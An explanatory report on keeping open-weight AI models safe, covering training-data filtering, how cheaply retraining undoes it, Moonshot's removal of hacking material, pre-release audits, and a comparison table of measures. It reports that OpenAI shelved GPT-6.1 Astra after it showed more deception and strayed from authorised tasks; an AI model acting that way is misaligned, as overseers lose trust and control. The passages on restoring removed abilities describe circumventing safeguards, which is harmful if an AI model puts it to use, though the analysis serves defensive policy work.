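Filtering the training data aims to stop a model from acquiring dangerous abilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with material related to biological threats removed. Software searched every document for a list of technical terms. The strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two of them, about 8–9% of the total. A milder filter sent some of those documents to a second program that checked whether they were dangerous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

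The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. But they could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it, for example through a search tool. Adding another defence reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who used several methods together.

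Later experiments have made filtering more selective. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens rather than whole documents, so that a useful text could stay without its one dangerous passage. Medicine served as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, and the resulting model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the most dangerous models are far larger than those tested.

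Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026), in *DETER*, went further by training their models to be bad at medicine. They removed medical documents from the training data, then after every 50 ordinary training steps took one step that made the model worse at predicting those documents. A model with 113 million parameters trained this way needed three times as much retraining as one trained only on filtered data before it could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. A model with about a billion parameters needed 20 times as much. The models lost little general ability, though they became noticeably worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

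The billion-parameter model needed twenty times as much retraining, but that was still only about two million tokens, roughly the length of 16 novels and about 0.01% of its original training data.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of undoing data filtering. They trained models to predict the properties of proteins, using data that excluded proteins from viruses. The filtering made the models worse at viral proteins but not at others, and the effect grew with model size. Retraining restored the lost performance even in the largest model, which had three billion parameters, for about $80 of computing. They estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Both figures assume that the person already has suitable data and enough skill, and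 Casper and colleagues say it's unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be.

Once one person restores the missing ability and uploads the result, everyone else can download it without needing any skill or data. A filter that would stop 999 out of 1,000 criminals may therefore protect very little if the last one shares the restored model. The filter protects more when those who could restore the ability have a reason to keep their version private, and it gives defenders some time before the first restored version appears.

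#### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

Filtering works best on subjects that people can separate from the rest of science, and hacking isn't one of them. Casper and colleagues list it among the abilities that may be too closely tied to useful ones to separate, because a model needs much the same skills to repair a software flaw as to exploit it. Moonshot's experience supports this. The company found that K3.1 Pro was getting better at hacking as training went on, and traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in a later stage. According to Maier, it removed both before publishing the weights but kept ordinary programming tasks.

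Moonshot then tested the model on real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since that model. An attacker who could try two flaws, each with an independent 81% chance of working, would succeed with at least one 96% of the time.

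Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), but it didn't promise to make the model bad at hacking. It said that closed models that had been available for at least three months were still better. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. If that is right, publishing K3.1 Pro gave attackers little they couldn't already download.

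The weakness of this principle is that every advance in closed models raises the level that Moonshot considers acceptable for open weights. Unlike closed models, which operators can switch off, open models can't be recalled. There is also less time to prepare defences. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

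Chinese developers may eventually have less choice about releasing model weights. In October the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. If publishing weights counts as exporting them, such a rule could stop a release that the developer thinks is acceptable.

### Audits before publication

Full-access audits are the UK AI Security Institute's other top choice. An outside auditor gets access to the model's weights and tests what the model can do after someone alters it, not just how it answers questions with its safeguards in place. The British and American institutes could not have learnt from the hosted version what K3 can do once altered. If auditors work on the developer's premises, the developer does not have to send out another copy that might leak.

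OpenAI ran tests of this kind itself before releasing gpt-oss. It postponed the release twice, and Sam Altman said the second delay, in July 2025, was for more safety tests, because nobody could pull the weights back once they were out. OpenAI's researchers then trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and hacking, and concluded that these remained below the company's threshold for high risk. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

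An audit can show more convincingly that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Attackers have years to work on published weights and will have techniques that the auditors didn't. Casper and colleagues note that inexpensive changes can already bring out abilities well beyond those a developer advertises. A sensible auditor would therefore want a margin between the measured ability and the level that would cause alarm, and would have to repeat the tests for each new version.

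Audits are useful only if the developer is willing to act on a bad result. Özcan and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, because monitoring is so difficult afterwards. The code is voluntary, so the decision to act stays with the developer, which may already have announced a release date.

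A company can hold back a model shortly before its planned release. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had intended to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

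Shelving a model is prevention rather than recall, because customers never receive it. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra as a hosted model, it could have switched it off later, but by then customers would have built products on it and might have protested as they did over GPT-4o. Even so, a shelved model can still do harm inside the company, and unless OpenAI deleted the weights, it has to protect them from theft.

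| Measure | What it preserves | When it stops working | Cost in openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting before publication | Complete recall | On publication, or after a theft | Users wait, and can't inspect or run the model themselves |
| Downloads for identified recipients | Recall from everyone on the list | At the first leak | Hobbyists and unknown researchers go without |
| Split or hardware-locked weights | The power to disable copies remotely | When someone rebuilds the missing part or extracts the weights | Users need a connection or special chips |
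| Protection against theft | The developer's control of every copy | After one undetected theft | Fewer staff and outside researchers can study the weights |
| Rehearsed shutdown with substitutes | A fast recall that users will accept | On publication, or if a partner refuses | None beyond that of hosting |
| Full-access audit | The choice not to publish | On publication | A delay of weeks or months |
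| Shelving a model | Control, with no users to lose it | After a theft | Nobody outside the company benefits from the model |
| Filtering training data | Less harm from copies that nobody can reach | When someone retrains the model or supplies the missing material | Honest researchers get a model that knows less |
| Tamper-resistant training | Time before a dangerous version appears | When one person undoes it and shares the result | Some loss of ability in neighbouring subjects |
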